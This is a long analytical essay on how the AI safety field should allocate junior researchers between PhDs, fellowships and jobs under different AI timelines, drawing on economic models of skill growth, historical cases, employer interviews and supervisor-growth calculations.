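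Tristan Cook wanted the community to estimate how many of its members should do PhDs. Alex Lawsen replied that deciding on fractions first is usually a bad way to allocate talent. Lawsen acknowledged not having argued for this, but an example supports it. Suppose a year of short-timeline work is worth twice as much as a year of long-timeline work. A student who would be four times as good at the long-timeline work should still do that work, but a quota could push her out of it.

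But personal fit alone can't settle the choice, because the value of one more person on any route depends on how many others have taken it. Kidd asked people to consider what would happen if everyone followed the procedure. One commenter answered that if they all did PhDs, the field would produce less research in the meantime, but also less bad research. A student can take this into account only if she knows what other people are doing.

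She would also want to know whether the field already favors short or long timelines too heavily. Ord thinks that governments and academics prepare too little for early AI, but that people who work on AI safety already hedge strongly against it and may even be betting on it. He admits that he can't be sure, because nobody can see all the work. His median for transformative AI is 2038, and he gives it only about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, so a project that takes five years to produce results keeps about 80% of its expected value. He lists PhDs and training students among such projects, though for a PhD the 80%, like Lawsen's 45%, is only the chance of finishing before transformative AI arrives.

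Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best option about half the time once they account for AI timelines. Someone with much shorter timelines than Ord's would reject long projects more often.

### What a mixed allocation would look like

Todd's 70% applies to the community as a whole, and experienced people are better placed than beginners to work on short timelines. Suppose the field has 3,000 experienced researchers and 1,000 newcomers, and wants 70% of them, or 2,800 people, to work on short timelines. If 80% of the experienced researchers do so, they supply 2,400 people, so only 400 newcomers need to join them and the other 600 can prepare for later deadlines. Even a field that wants most of its people working on short timelines could therefore have most of its newcomers plan for longer ones.

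The 400 would do a fellowship and go straight into research on current models, ideally in teams that already have good mentors. Many of the 600 would also start with a fellowship, since it shows whether they have a talent for research. Those preparing for the mid-2030s might then do a short PhD, or spend two or three years in a job where they can choose some of their own questions. The long PhDs would go to the students who would gain most from them, preferably with supervisors who let them work on safety from the start.

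None of these people has to stick to one timeline. Forethought points out that work aimed at short timelines also builds a research community that can turn to other problems if AI takes longer. If the deadline hasn't arrived by the end of 2029, some of the 400 could start a PhD with several years of research behind them. Switching from a PhD to short-timeline work is harder, because a student halfway through a theoretical dissertation when the deadline starts to look close may have little to offer a team working on current models.

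A funder could pay for places on every route, let people choose by fit, and offer more money wherever too few good applicants come forward. To do this, it would have to know how many people are preparing for each timeline. Delaney suggests analyzing how the community currently divides its effort. Fellowships and PhD funders could start by asking every applicant which timeline they are planning for.

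## What is lost by leaving slow training early, and can it be recovered?

Some people who plan for an early deadline will leave a PhD halfway through, and others will never start one. If that decision turns out to be premature, how much they lose depends mostly on how much they learn in the job they take instead and whether they can still do a PhD later.

### How research skill builds on itself

A student who has already run ten experiments will probably learn more from the next one than a beginner would, because she can tell a surprising result from a bug. Ben-Porath (1967), in *The Production of Human Capital and the Life Cycle of Earnings*, built this idea into an economic model. It treats skill as a stock, a bit like a factory's machines, which people can use either to earn money or to produce more skill. Leaving out tuition and forgetting, the skill that someone gains in a year is

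a × (s × K)^b

Here *K* is the skill she already has, *s* is the share of her time she spends learning, and *a* is her ability to learn. The exponent *b* measures how strongly existing skill speeds up learning. If *b* is 0, existing skill makes no difference and she gains the same amount every year. If *b* is 1, she gains in proportion to what she already has. Ben-Porath mostly assumed a value in between.

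In full-time training *s* is 1, so whenever *b* is above 0 a student gains more skill each year than the year before. The table shows how the gains are spread over a five-year PhD that quadruples her skill.

| Effect of existing skill | First two years | Last three years | Final year alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (*b* = 0) | 40% | 60% | 20% |
| Moderate (*b* = 0.5) | 32% | 68% | 25% |
| Strong (*b* = 1) | 25% | 75% | 32% |

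A student who leaves a five-year PhD after two years has completed 40% of the time but may have gained only a quarter to a third of the skill. This estimate assumes a fourfold increase, which is an invented figure. With a smaller increase, the gains would be spread more evenly over the five years.

The effect may not be this strong. Ben-Porath thought existing skill clearly helps during full-time training. For people who divide their time between work and learning, he assumed that a skilled person learns more in an hour but also gives up work that is worth more, and that the two cancel exactly. He admitted that he assumed this partly for convenience. At least one later estimate from earnings data rejected the assumption and found that more skilled people added to their skill more slowly. Research may differ from the ordinary careers in that data, but the result is a reason not to assume that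 skill always compounds.

In Ben-Porath's model, a person who starts with more skill should also stop full-time training sooner, other things being equal. This would apply to someone who begins a PhD after several years as a research engineer. Extra skill becomes less valuable as the end of a career approaches, because less time remains to use it. An AI deadline would work like an early retirement date for everyone at once. But Ben-Porath left out uncertainty and assumed that people know their retirement date.

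### When little is lost

People also learn at work, so comparing the last three years of a PhD with learning nothing overstates their value. Ben-Porath noted that in many jobs nobody can separate the hours of learning from the hours of working, and that jobs differ in how much of each they offer.

Suppose the student leaves after two years, *b* is 0.5, and she learns half as fast in her job as she would have in the PhD. Three years later she has 2.9 times the skill she started with, whereas the PhD would have given her four times. She reaches four times after another three years in the job, so leaving early delays that level of skill but doesn't put it out of reach. If the job teaches her as fast as the PhD would have, she loses no skill by leaving.

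How quickly someone can recover the missed training depends a lot on their job. In the comments on *Whether you should do a PhD doesn’t depend much on timelines*, an independent researcher who had avoided a PhD, partly because industry paid better, said that picking up what PhD students normally learn took a lot more initiative. They wanted more contact with academics so they could do more rigorous work and publish more, and they worried that their lower prestige would hinder some plans. They still thought skipping the PhD was worth it, because they could learn only the skills that were useful for alignment.

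A student also loses less if her thesis has no bearing on safety. She gives up no safety research by leaving, and she may quickly learn more about which problems matter. She might still lose practice in judging whether a project will work. That skill probably carries over from one area of machine learning to another, but less well from a field like database theory.

When a student leaves a PhD early, the field can lose more than she does, because research leads train other people. Suppose she would have graduated in 2032 and then supervised three new people a year until a deadline in 2036. If she leaves and doesn't become a research lead, those twelve people need another supervisor. If other supervisors have room for them, the field loses little beyond her own work. If not, it also loses part of their training.

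### Applying without deciding

A junior researcher can apply to PhDs now and decide later whether to start one. In *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, Bilal Chughtai argued in November 2024 that junior safety researchers without firm plans should consider applying even if they doubt that they want a PhD. He guessed that applying takes a few days of full-time work, or up to a few weeks for careful applications to many places, plus fees of around $80 per application. If admitted, the researcher can start almost a year later, when she will know more, or turn the offer down.

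80,000 Hours made much the same argument in *Why you should consider applying for grad school* (2017), before today's short timelines, because people it had recently coached were more reluctant to apply than it thought they should be. Short timelines probably strengthen the argument, since there is now a lot of news about AI every year.

By a rough calculation, applying can be worthwhile even if she probably won't end up accepting an offer. Suppose applying takes two weeks, and missing this year's round would lose her a quarter of a year's work if she later wanted a PhD. Applying is then worthwhile if she sees more than about a 15% chance that she will both get an offer and want to accept it. For someone with no research experience and no strong references, the chance of a good offer may be lower than that.

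Readers of Chughtai's post disagreed about how long an application takes. One asked two chatbots, which estimated 37 to 59 hours for one application, spread over four to six weeks. Another, who had once applied in two weeks and got an offer, thought this far too high. Several agreed that reference letters are the hardest part to arrange late, and one suggested offering to draft them. The reader who had asked the chatbots then decided to apply. Many American deadlines fall around December 15, so a student finishing her degree in December 2026 would have to ask for letters right away.

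Chughtai says an applicant can even wait until September to decide whether to start, though she should be open with her advisor about it. This is easy for her but harder on other people, because if she accepts in April and withdraws in September, the professor may not be able to fill the place that year.

She could also ask to start a year later. Many departments agree to this, but they don't have to, and the advisor's grant may have run out by then. Starting the PhD in autumn 2028 would let someone do the Anthropic fellowship in 2027 and then an extension first.

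### Taking leave, quitting and going back

PhD students in a poor environment can work elsewhere without leaving their program. Chughtai suggests that they visit another university's lab or work from an AI safety hub in Berkeley, Boston or London.

A student who takes a full-time job usually needs a leave of absence. Stanford allows graduate students up to a year of leave at a time and two years in total. A student who stays away longer has to apply for reinstatement, and her department can refuse, for example because it can no longer fund her. Oxford lets doctoral students suspend their studies for up to three terms at a time and six terms in total. Students at either university need approval for the leave, and their stipends normally stop while they are away. In the United States, a student visa generally doesn't let foreign students take a year off and work there.

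Quitting takes only a few weeks, but people find it hard. Before starting a PhD, the former student who wrote *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* planned to review the choice later and leave if it was no longer right. When the time came, the student no longer believed that the work would have any impact. The plan made it easier to quit, and quitting turned out very well. The former student thinks that many more people should quit and that some stay because leaving would feel like failure. One commenter objected that a PhD is the easiest source of funding for people who want to do research and don't yet have a doctorate.

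Chughtai also warns that a student who leaves may upset her advisor and harm the wider safety community. A professor who has lost two students to AI companies might well hesitate to take another.

Going back takes far longer. Suppose she quits, then decides in January 2029 to finish after all. If her old department won't take her back, she has to apply elsewhere in December 2029 and start in September 2030, 20 months after deciding to return. She may also have to repeat courses and find an advisor who wants to supervise her topic.

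This seems to favor staying enrolled, but Lawsen's point about changing course implies that being able to quit helps only if she gets a warning before the deadline. If AI progress is likely to speed up very suddenly, being able to quit is less valuable than it looks, and taking the job first becomes more attractive.

### A student two years in

Suppose a safety organization offers a job to a student who has finished two years of a five-year PhD. She has spent those two years whatever she decides, so they aren't in themselves a reason to stay. They matter only because she has now finished her courses, has three years left instead of five, and keeps the skill she has gained.

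She thinks the deadline is equally likely to be two years away or ten. A year in the job is worth 1, and a year of PhD research is worth 0.5. If she finishes the PhD, each later year is worth 1.5. The table compares four choices, two of which assume that after a year in the job she will know which deadline is right.

| Choice | Deadline in two years | Deadline in ten years | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
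| Stay and finish the PhD | 1 | 12 | 6.5 |
| Quit and keep the job | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Take a year's leave, and return only if the deadline is far away | 2 | 11.5 | 6.75 |
| Quit, and start a new PhD only if the deadline is far away | 2 | 10 | 6 |

In the last row, she spends two years in the job, including the wait to start a new PhD, and four years on that PhD. That leaves too little time for the second PhD to gain her anything. Taking leave is better because she can return at once and needs only three more years to finish.

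If her only options are to stay or quit, she should stay if finishing would make a year of her work at least 1.36 times as valuable. For someone with the same beliefs and a similar job offer who hadn't started a PhD, the degree would have to double the value of her work, because it would take five years and she would spend the first year and a half on courses. It could therefore be right for the first to finish her PhD and for the second not to start one.

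In this example, a leave beats both staying and quitting if finishing would make her work between 1.25 and 2 times as valuable. She should stay if the multiple is higher and quit if it is lower. The leave is less useful if she learns little about the deadline during the year. If she learned nothing and returned anyway, her average would be 6.5, the same as if she had stayed. In practice she would learn something, but probably not enough to be sure. The organization may also want someone who will stay longer than a year.

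### The science students of the Second World War

During World War II, the United States interrupted the training of most of a generation of scientists. *Science—the Endless Frontier* (Bush, 1945), a report to the president by the head of the government's wartime research office, estimated that about 150,000 students would have earned bachelor's degrees in science and technology if not for the war. It also estimated that by 1955 the country would be short about 17,000 people with advanced degrees, roughly ten years' output at the prewar average of 1,649 science PhDs a year.

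Few of these students had left to do war research. The armed forces took all the physically fit graduate students in science except about 2,400, who did civilian war research. Stone, in *Student Draft Deferment and US Higher Education*, also found that neither working scientists nor science students were exempt from service. Bush thought the military took too many of them and often wasted their talents, and he believed no other country in the war had gone so far.

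The yearly number of new American PhDs recovered quickly after the Second World War. The National Academies' *Historical Trends* counts 3,484 in all fields in 1941, 1,634 in 1945, 3,940 in 1948 and 6,535 in 1950. Physics grew especially fast. According to Optica, the number of new physics PhDs doubled every 1.7 years from 1945 to 1951 and reached about 500 a year, compared with 150 just before the war.

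It is less clear whether the country made up the total it lost, because nobody knows how many people would have graduated without the war. The number of science doctorates awarded each year, including those in psychology and the social sciences, had grown by about 5% a year since 1930. If that growth had continued from 1941, universities would have awarded about 41,300 from 1942 to 1954. They awarded about 40,700, so the gap had almost closed. But if the number had grown by 7% a year, the average for all PhDs over the century to 1974, the total would have been 47,800, leaving a shortfall of about 7,000. Either way, the loss was much smaller than Bush's report had predicted.

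A second shortage came later, when the number of new PhDs fell in 1956 and didn't pass its 1955 level until 1959. The National Academies attribute this to the war's interruption of undergraduate education, whose effects took more than a decade to reach the doctoral level. If a field recruits few beginners for several years, the shortage might likewise become apparent only long afterwards.

So many people could study after the war partly because the GI Bill paid for veterans' education. The National Academies say this opened education to millions who couldn't otherwise have afforded it. The committee that advised Bush on scientific talent thought the bill didn't go far enough for scientists. The bill guaranteed most veterans only one year of education, with more for those who had served longer. The committee wanted up to six years for perhaps 5,000 talented veterans from each birth year. It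 also urged universities to help veterans finish sooner, since some had lost five years and might not come back otherwise.

*Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas* (Kaiser, 2012) argues that the recovery's explosive growth after the war put great strain on the intellectual coherence of fields such as physics. Degree counts can't show whether the new graduates were trained as well as the earlier ones, or whether the people who left came back. Many of the 1950 graduates may have done a PhD only because of the GI Bill, and some of the 1941 students never returned.

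For AI safety, the comparison is useful only if the deadline turns out to be late. After the war, the country had years to train people, but there may be no such period after an early deadline. Students who leave a PhD for a safety job should also have less to catch up on than the soldiers did, because they keep doing research, while most soldiers did no science for several years.

She has nothing like the GI Bill to pay for her return to training, though. A funder that wants more people to take urgent jobs now could promise to cover that return. Three years of stipend at $45,000 a year comes to $135,000, about what Anthropic budgets for one fellow's pay and computing over four months. The funder would pay only if the deadline turned out to be far enough away that people wanted to go back.

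## What happens if the field lacks senior researchers when it needs them?

Paying for people to return to training works only if experienced researchers are free to supervise them. AI safety could run short of supervisors for two reasons. Too many trainees might still be in slow training when the deadline nears (the late pivot), or most people might take the fast route and never develop into research leads.

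Suppose 100 people enter the field in autumn 2027 and the deadline falls at the end of 2030. If they all start American PhDs, they will be in their fourth year by then, and hardly anyone will have finished. If they all do fellowships and then take jobs, they will have about three years of experience. Most will be good at running experiments, but perhaps only ten will be able to choose a team's questions and supervise its members.

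Employers in 2030 would lack senior researchers in both cases, but the remedies would differ. The PhD students would mostly need more time, which may not help the fast-track fellows, since someone who has carried out other people's projects for three years can easily do so for ten. The fellows would need practice at choosing research questions, and someone to tell them when they choose badly.

A fast-growing field will be short of senior people even if it makes neither mistake. If it grows by 40% a year, as Todd estimated in 2023, and nobody leaves, only 19% of its members will have been in it for at least five years, which is about how long Gleave thinks it takes to become a research lead. With 20% growth, 40% would have. So a shortage today isn't good evidence that fellowships fail to produce leads, or that too many people are doing PhDs.

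### What employers report

Most of what we know about the shortage comes from interviews. MATS Research conducted 23 in late 2025, choosing organizations from across the field, including AI labs, nonprofits, companies, think tanks, funders and government bodies. John Teichman did all the interviews, mostly with founders, team leads and hiring managers. The resulting summary of impressions rarely gives the number of interviewees who held a view, and it draws on fewer interviews about governance than about technical work.

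According to these interviewees, a senior researcher can mentor only a limited number of juniors before the quality of the mentoring drops. So even organizations with plenty of money hire people who need almost no supervision, usually experienced researchers who can set their own agenda, and turn down people who might be very good after a year of guidance. Some large organizations were exceptions, because they had room for more staff but couldn't get internal approval to hire them.

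Since three-month fellowships often don't show who can work independently, some employers wanted to watch candidates for longer. Others wanted four-week work trials, which would let them assess four to five times as many people but produce less research. They also wanted mentors to fill in a standard evaluation of each fellow, covering qualities such as research taste and independence.

Ryan Kidd of MATS described the same problem in Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast interview. He said Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year and FAR.AI was doubling. He believed one person on the Anthropic team had 18 direct reports. When a team grows this fast, its managers have to ask whether a candidate is worth the extra management and whether the candidate could soon manage others. Kidd said this is why many people who learn new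 skills still can't get hired. He also said that people who arrive at MATS with research experience do much better on average, and that staying in academia for a PhD is a strong option for many.

Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, has a similar complaint. METR had 35 staff in August 2026 and advertised salaries of up to $503,000. Barnes said METR would like to be many times larger and could raise the money, but couldn't find the people, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), which summarizes a Business Insider interview.

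Lawmakers may soon increase the demand for such people. In July 2026, Illinois passed a law that requires outside auditors to check whether AI companies keep their own safety promises. A bill in Massachusetts would add independent evaluations of catastrophic risk roughly every four months, or about 18 a year if it covered six companies. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) reports that there aren't enough people with the right skills, and that training them may take longer than many people realize. Representative Sara Jacobs said that a federal bill she is preparing would have the government do some of the auditing until independent auditors are ready, but this would help only if the government could find auditors itself.

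### How the shortage has changed since 2024

MATS had done a similar study in the winter and spring of 2024. For *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, yams, Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 researchers, leaders, funders and policy experts for 30 minutes to two hours each. They sorted researchers into three types. Connectors develop new research directions by linking theory to experiments. Iterators run experiments quickly and learn from the results. Amplifiers know enough to follow the research but are best at managing people and projects. A research lead could be a Connector or a very experienced Iterator.

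In 2024, nearly everyone wanted to hire Iterators. Organizations with 10 to 30 staff wanted Amplifiers even more, because their founders could no longer manage everyone themselves. Hardly anyone wanted Connectors, because most small organizations existed to pursue their founder's idea and had no use for a second person with a different one. One interviewee said the field already had a lot of "idea guys" whose ideas weren't very good.

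By late 2025, employers still mostly wanted Iterators, but Teichman had the impression that they increasingly wanted ones who could also choose research directions, partly because they expected AI to take over routine experiments. The comparison is weak because MATS didn't formally check how the 2024 findings had held up, and differences in who was interviewed could explain some of the change.

Good Connectors may have been scarce in 2024 even though demand for them was low. Kidd says that anyone who is good at this work is usually already employed, and perhaps leading an organization. A shortage of people who could start new research directions might therefore never appear in job advertisements, and the field would notice it only as a lack of good new directions.

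The 2024 study also explains why short programs don't quickly relieve the shortage. Developing the skills to contribute meaningfully took years in most cases, and the main MATS program lasted ten weeks. MATS therefore relied heavily on selection and preferred applicants who were already "90 percent of the way there". Such a program can speed up people who are nearly ready, but they need to have had most of their training elsewhere.

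*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, late April 2026) reviewed about three years of published material on hiring and concluded that the field has a strong supply of young technical researchers but too few senior people to mentor them, and that research managers are particularly hard to find. Zurek acknowledges relying heavily on posts by MATS and Kidd, which is mostly why the review agrees with MATS. Zurek had been in AI safety for only four months. The review also cites research by BlueDot that reached the same conclusion.

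Zurek found that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, even though many accept under 3% of applicants. Mentors' time probably isn't what limits a program with empty places. Its selectors must think the remaining applicants aren't good enough. They may be wrong about some of them, since applications seem to predict performance poorly, so filling the empty places with applicants they narrowly rejected could be a cheap way to train more people. But it wouldn't help the fellows find jobs afterwards, because employers want people who need no supervision.

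### Are generalists scarcer than researchers?

In spring 2026, Kairos and Constellation argued that the hardest people to find are generalists rather than senior researchers. These generalists include program managers, chiefs of staff, recruiters and people who can run an organization. They based this on two years of running talent programs, their own hiring and about 30 conversations with leaders in the field.

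By one count, about seven fellowships train people for work other than research. They take around 300 fellows a year, while research fellowships take seven or eight times as many. This split roughly matches the existing workforce, which has only a few hundred people in non-research roles.

Their evidence from job advertisements is stronger. They report that a research post often attracts dozens of qualified applicants. Other posts may attract hundreds of applicants, but often only zero to five are competent, committed to the mission and familiar with AI safety. But the number who qualify depends on how much familiarity the employer demands. A commenter on Zurek's review noted that the environmental and labor movements have tens of thousands of experienced organizers, and suggested that people in AI safety were looking in the wrong places.

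This view is compatible with what MATS found. If forty good junior researchers apply for a post and the team has time to supervise only one, it has plenty of researchers to choose from but still lacks supervisors. The two shortages also overlap, since Kairos and Constellation count someone who manages research projects as a generalist, and MATS counts them as an Amplifier. Kairos and Constellation claim that generalists are harder to find than researchers, not that they matter more. They also think additional researchers are adding less than before, especially those outside the top 10%.

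Kairos and Constellation think motivated junior people can learn generalist work fairly quickly, and that training them is worthwhile even with timelines under three years. They have an interest in this argument, because they made it while announcing a three-month residency for 15 to 30 generalists. MATS, which trains mostly researchers, has interests too. If Kairos and Constellation are right, a student who is good at organizing people has another option besides the PhD and the research fellowship.

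### How fast can the number of supervisors grow?

A simple model shows why the field can't quickly produce more senior researchers. Suppose each senior supervises *k* trainees at a time, training takes *L* years, and a share *f* of trainees become seniors who supervise others. After *L* years, each senior has produced *fk* new ones, so the total is 1 + *fk* times as large. If this continues, the number of seniors grows at a continuous yearly rate of

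ln(1 + fk) / L

If each senior researcher has three trainees, training takes five years, and half of the trainees become supervisors, this comes to about 18% a year. The table shows the results for other values.

| Trainees per senior | Years of training | Share who become supervisors | Years for seniors to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 50% | 3.8 |
| 6 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 6 | 5 | 25% | 3.8 |
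| 3 | 2 | 50% | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 15% | 3.7 |
| 1 | 5 | 50% | 8.5 |

Cutting training from five years to two helps more than doubling the number of trainees per senior does. Each senior can start a new group sooner, and by then the people in the previous group are already supervising others.

Fewer people may become good supervisors after two years than after five, but the share would have to fall from 50% to about 15% before the two routes produced senior researchers equally fast. That margin is probably the best argument for fast-track programs as a source of research leads. Nobody knows whether the real share is above 15%, because no program has followed its fellows for long enough. The argument also assumes that a supervisor with two years of training is as good as one with five. If supervisors with less training are worse, their own trainees may be less likely to become supervisors, and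 growth will slow with each generation.

Adding trainees has a similar problem. If each senior researcher takes on six trainees instead of three, but the share who become supervisors halves, the field gains no extra supervisors. MATS's interviewees worried about this loss of quality.

An employer that avoids people who need supervision saves its seniors' time. But if seniors end up with one trainee each instead of three, the number of seniors takes 8.5 years to double instead of 3.8 (last row of the table). An organization that trains people may lose them to one that doesn't, so it has little reason to take on more trainees. A funder could pay organizations specifically for the time their seniors spend on training.

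People also leave the field. If 10% of seniors and trainees quit each year, doubling would take almost nine years with five-year training and about two years with two-year training.

Teams can grow much faster than this for a while by hiring from other organizations and fields. If a field started with three juniors per senior, and the number of juniors doubled every year while the number of seniors grew at the rate in the first row, it would have about 14 juniors per senior after three years, not far from the 18 reports that Kidd mentioned.

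The model also gives an estimate of when seniors should stop training their replacements. Suppose each trainee takes up 10% of a senior's time. If training lasts five years and half of the trainees succeed, producing each new supervisor takes one year of a senior's work. The new supervisor then needs a year to make up for that time, so the deadline has to be at least six years away. With two-year training and the same success rate, it has to be at least 2.4 years away, or 3.3 years if just 15% succeed. These figures ignore the research that trainees do during training, which may be a good enough reason to supervise them even when the deadline is close. But a field that expects its deadline in about four years can't count on people who start a PhD now to supervise anyone before then.

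### When mathematics students lost their professors

The model treats all supervisors as equally good, but their quality may matter a lot. This is hard to measure because the best students usually choose the best departments and would probably have done well anyway. Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, got around this problem by studying what happened to PhD students when the Nazi government dismissed professors from their departments.

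In April 1933, the Nazi government passed a law that removed Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most professors. By the end of 1934, the law had forced out 41 of Germany's 224 mathematics professors, or 18%. They included some of the most eminent mathematicians of the time, such as John von Neumann and Richard Courant. The 41 had produced 47% of the country's top mathematics research, weighted by later citations. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 professors and Berlin lost 5 of 13, while Hamburg and Munich lost none.

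The universities couldn't fill many of the dismissed professors' positions for years. There were few suitable candidates without a post, and the states didn't want to pay a new professor's salary on top of the dismissed one's pension.

Waldinger used records of all 690 people who earned mathematics PhDs at German universities between 1923 and 1938. He compared the change in students' results in departments that lost professors with the change in departments that didn't. He measured a department's quality by the average number of citations its professors' work from 1925 to 1932 eventually received. The table shows the estimated effect of raising that quality by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much departments differ.

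| Outcome for the student | Average | Effect of better professors |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Later became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Had any lifetime citations | 30% | +16 percentage points |
| Number of lifetime citations | 11 | +6.3 |

These large effects help answer the earlier question of whether a good PhD teaches people anything or only selects people who were already good. At least in this case, better professors made a difference to their students. Some of that difference may have come from contacts and recommendations, but those can't easily explain why other mathematicians cited the students' work more.

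A companion study, *Peer Effects in Science*, looked at the professors who kept their jobs. The quality of their local colleagues didn't affect how much they produced, although having good co-authors did. This is probably because established researchers have contacts elsewhere, while students still depend on their own department. A field that loses its best senior researchers may therefore keep producing good work for years, with the damage becoming clear only when the next generation should be taking over.

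Waldinger also said that the harm didn't come merely from having fewer professors per student, according to Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010). This is at most weak evidence that good supervisors should take on more trainees before a field turns to weaker supervisors. The ratio in the study counted all of a department's mathematics students, most of whom never did a PhD, so we can infer little from it about how many doctoral students one professor can supervise well.

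The comparison with AI safety has other limits. Some of these students lost a supervisor halfway through a dissertation, which is different from never having had a good one. The study also measured professors' quality by their research, so it can't show whether a brilliant researcher who mentors badly makes a better supervisor than a mediocre one who mentors well. Still, it provides much better causal evidence than any study of AI safety training so far, and it gives a good reason to worry about promoting people to supervise before they are ready.

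### Quicker sources of senior people

The field could also recruit experienced researchers from other fields. If it trains 20 new senior researchers a year, recruiting another 20 this way each year would double the rate at which it gains them. The recruits would already know how to supervise and how to tell whether a project will work, but they would still have to learn which results matter for safety.

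Few senior researchers enter the field through fellowships. The median MATS fellow is 27, and about 15% of fellows have a PhD, according to Kidd. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent*, a forum post from 2026, says it is unreasonable to ask someone with an established career to quit, take a large pay cut and join a three-month program with no job at the end. The post suggests finding people by their records and inviting them directly. It describes an event called Praxis, whose organizers looked up the most successful competitive debaters of the past decade, gave them some reading and two days of talks, and then helped those interested apply for positions. The post proposes trying this with mathematicians and physicists, and offering grants to those who decide to change careers.

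The author thinks a week of reading and a weekend workshop could teach experienced people what they need to know about AI safety. That may be enough for someone who will run an office or manage communications, but it seems far too short for someone who will choose research questions. In 2024, yams and colleagues thought that organizations could often hire Amplifiers with little background in AI safety, but that Iterators from other fields could need six months or more to prepare. They thought hiring Connectors from outside the field was nearly impossible, because people learn to reason about AI safety mainly by spending a lot of time doing it.

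A commenter on the Praxis proposal was also reluctant to make changing careers too easy, because the difficulty keeps out people who aren't committed. The commenter worried that champion debaters might persuade the field to pursue the wrong strategy. These concerns have some merit, but the difficulty also keeps out committed people with children and mortgages. Zurek reports that organizations hiring for senior operations jobs mostly find committed juniors or experienced people who don't share their mission.

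For researchers, a year or two of paid work alongside people who already know the field is probably more realistic than a weekend. The MATS Residency offers roughly this, but to at most 30 people a year.

Research managers are another way to help existing seniors supervise more trainees. MATS gives each fellow a research manager as well as a mentor, and Kidd says Google similarly separates managing people from directing research. Suppose a senior spends three hours a week on each trainee, half of it on planning, motivation and checking that work is on schedule. If a manager takes over that half, the senior can supervise six trainees in the time three used to take. In the model, this cuts the doubling time from 3.8 years to 2.5, provided the trainees still get as much advice about research.

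A research manager needs enough research experience to notice when a project is going wrong, but doesn't have to be a great researcher. Several employers told yams and colleagues that people with strong research vision tended to be worse at compromise, which the job requires. These employers preferred to hire for people skills and leave the vision to existing leaders. Kidd compares finding someone with both people skills and enough research experience to hitting two bullseyes.

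Some PhD students who find that they would rather run projects than invent them might make very good managers. They may not consider management because, as Zurek notes, AI safety tends to reward researchers more than leaders and managers. Zurek also suspects that researchers sometimes take over management out of duty when an organization can't find a leader. If so, the shortage of managers makes the shortage of researchers worse.

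The field could also pay for engineers at outside companies. In *How much technical talent is there*, Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) estimated how many people at consulting firms could do machine learning research. They screened 2,121 organizations and kept 403 that appeared to offer machine learning services, which together had about 3.27 million employees. Two people rated 585 résumés by hand, and the researchers used those ratings to test keyword searches and language models that could rate many more. Their median estimate was 1,121 qualified people, with an 80% chance that the true number was between 252 and 3,165.

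The range is wide because Schons and colleagues were looking for about one employee in 3,000. Their best method identified 79% of the qualified people in the test set but also accepted 7% of the others. Across 3.27 million employees, a 7% error rate would produce over 200,000 false positives, so the estimate depends heavily on the statistical correction. The method could also miss people. It found only nine machine learning researchers among Anthropic's 2,000 employees, which they admit is implausibly low and blame on missing data and assumptions suited to consultancies.

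They also tested firms directly. They approached 97 companies, over half of them not on the list of 403. Twenty applied, and eight did a three-day trial in the summer of 2025. The task was to write code that makes a model forget selected information in stages, and to add that code to an existing system for testing models. Three firms scored over 90%, two got a conditional recommendation and three failed. Leading AI models of the time scored 30% to 40%, but today's models are much stronger, so the firms' advantage may have shrunk or disappeared.

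The trial shows that some consultancies can do difficult technical work at short notice, though the eight firms chose to apply and can't represent the whole industry. Two firms did the trial for free, and the others charged between $45 and $350 an hour. Even the best firms wanted an outside "vision holder", such as a senior alignment researcher, to specify the goals and take responsibility for the research direction.

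Consultancies therefore provide more Iterators but not research leads. They still save some supervision, because an experienced team needs less help with the code than new fellows do. A senior researcher with a well-defined project and nobody to carry it out could get a lot from such a team, but one who already has 18 people reporting to them would struggle to find time to direct it.

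## Does AI that does research make long training worth more or less?

Given a well-defined project, AI agents can now write the code and run the experiments, which is much of what those consultancies offered. This gives a student reasons both for and against spending more than five years on a PhD.

If AI takes over the coding, running and debugging that juniors usually do, a team can test many more ideas, and somebody has to choose which ones. Good judgment would then be scarcer, and long training would be worth more. But AI may later take over judgment as well. If that happens in 2031, a student who enrolled in 2027 and hasn't yet graduated will have spent four years learning something AI can do.

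Both could easily happen, one after the other. The value of her PhD would then depend on how long the gap between them is and whether she finishes in time to use it.

### What employers expect

The employers that MATS Research interviewed in late 2025 expected demand for junior technical execution to fall within two to five years. They thought research taste, strategic judgment, people skills and the ability to direct AI systems would matter more. Most of the technical organizations expected Connectors, who start new research directions, to become more valuable within two years.

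Their experience with software was part of the reason. Some teams at frontier labs said their processes had "completely changed" in three years, and that they were moving toward agents that build entire features. Senior engineers got far more out of these agents than junior ones. The seniors noticed badly designed code and told the agent what to fix, while juniors often accepted it and someone had to rewrite it later.

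Usage data fit this account. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. People typically decided what to do and left Claude to decide how. The more someone knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction. People with more knowledge therefore seem to get more out of agents, although experts may have just had bigger tasks to hand over.

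Some evidence also comes from hiring, though not from research jobs. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2025), a study of American payroll records, estimated that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations, while employment of experienced workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. If entry-level research jobs follow the same pattern, skipping the PhD becomes less attractive, because the job the student would have taken instead is harder to get.

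Employers' forecasts could still be wrong, and even correct ones might not help her. One reader of the MATS interviews asked what would happen if the jobs for Connectors never appeared. That worry is reasonable, since hardly anyone wanted to hire Connectors in 2024, and an organization can value new research directions without wanting to pay a newcomer to find one.

### How much is judgment worth when experiments are cheap?

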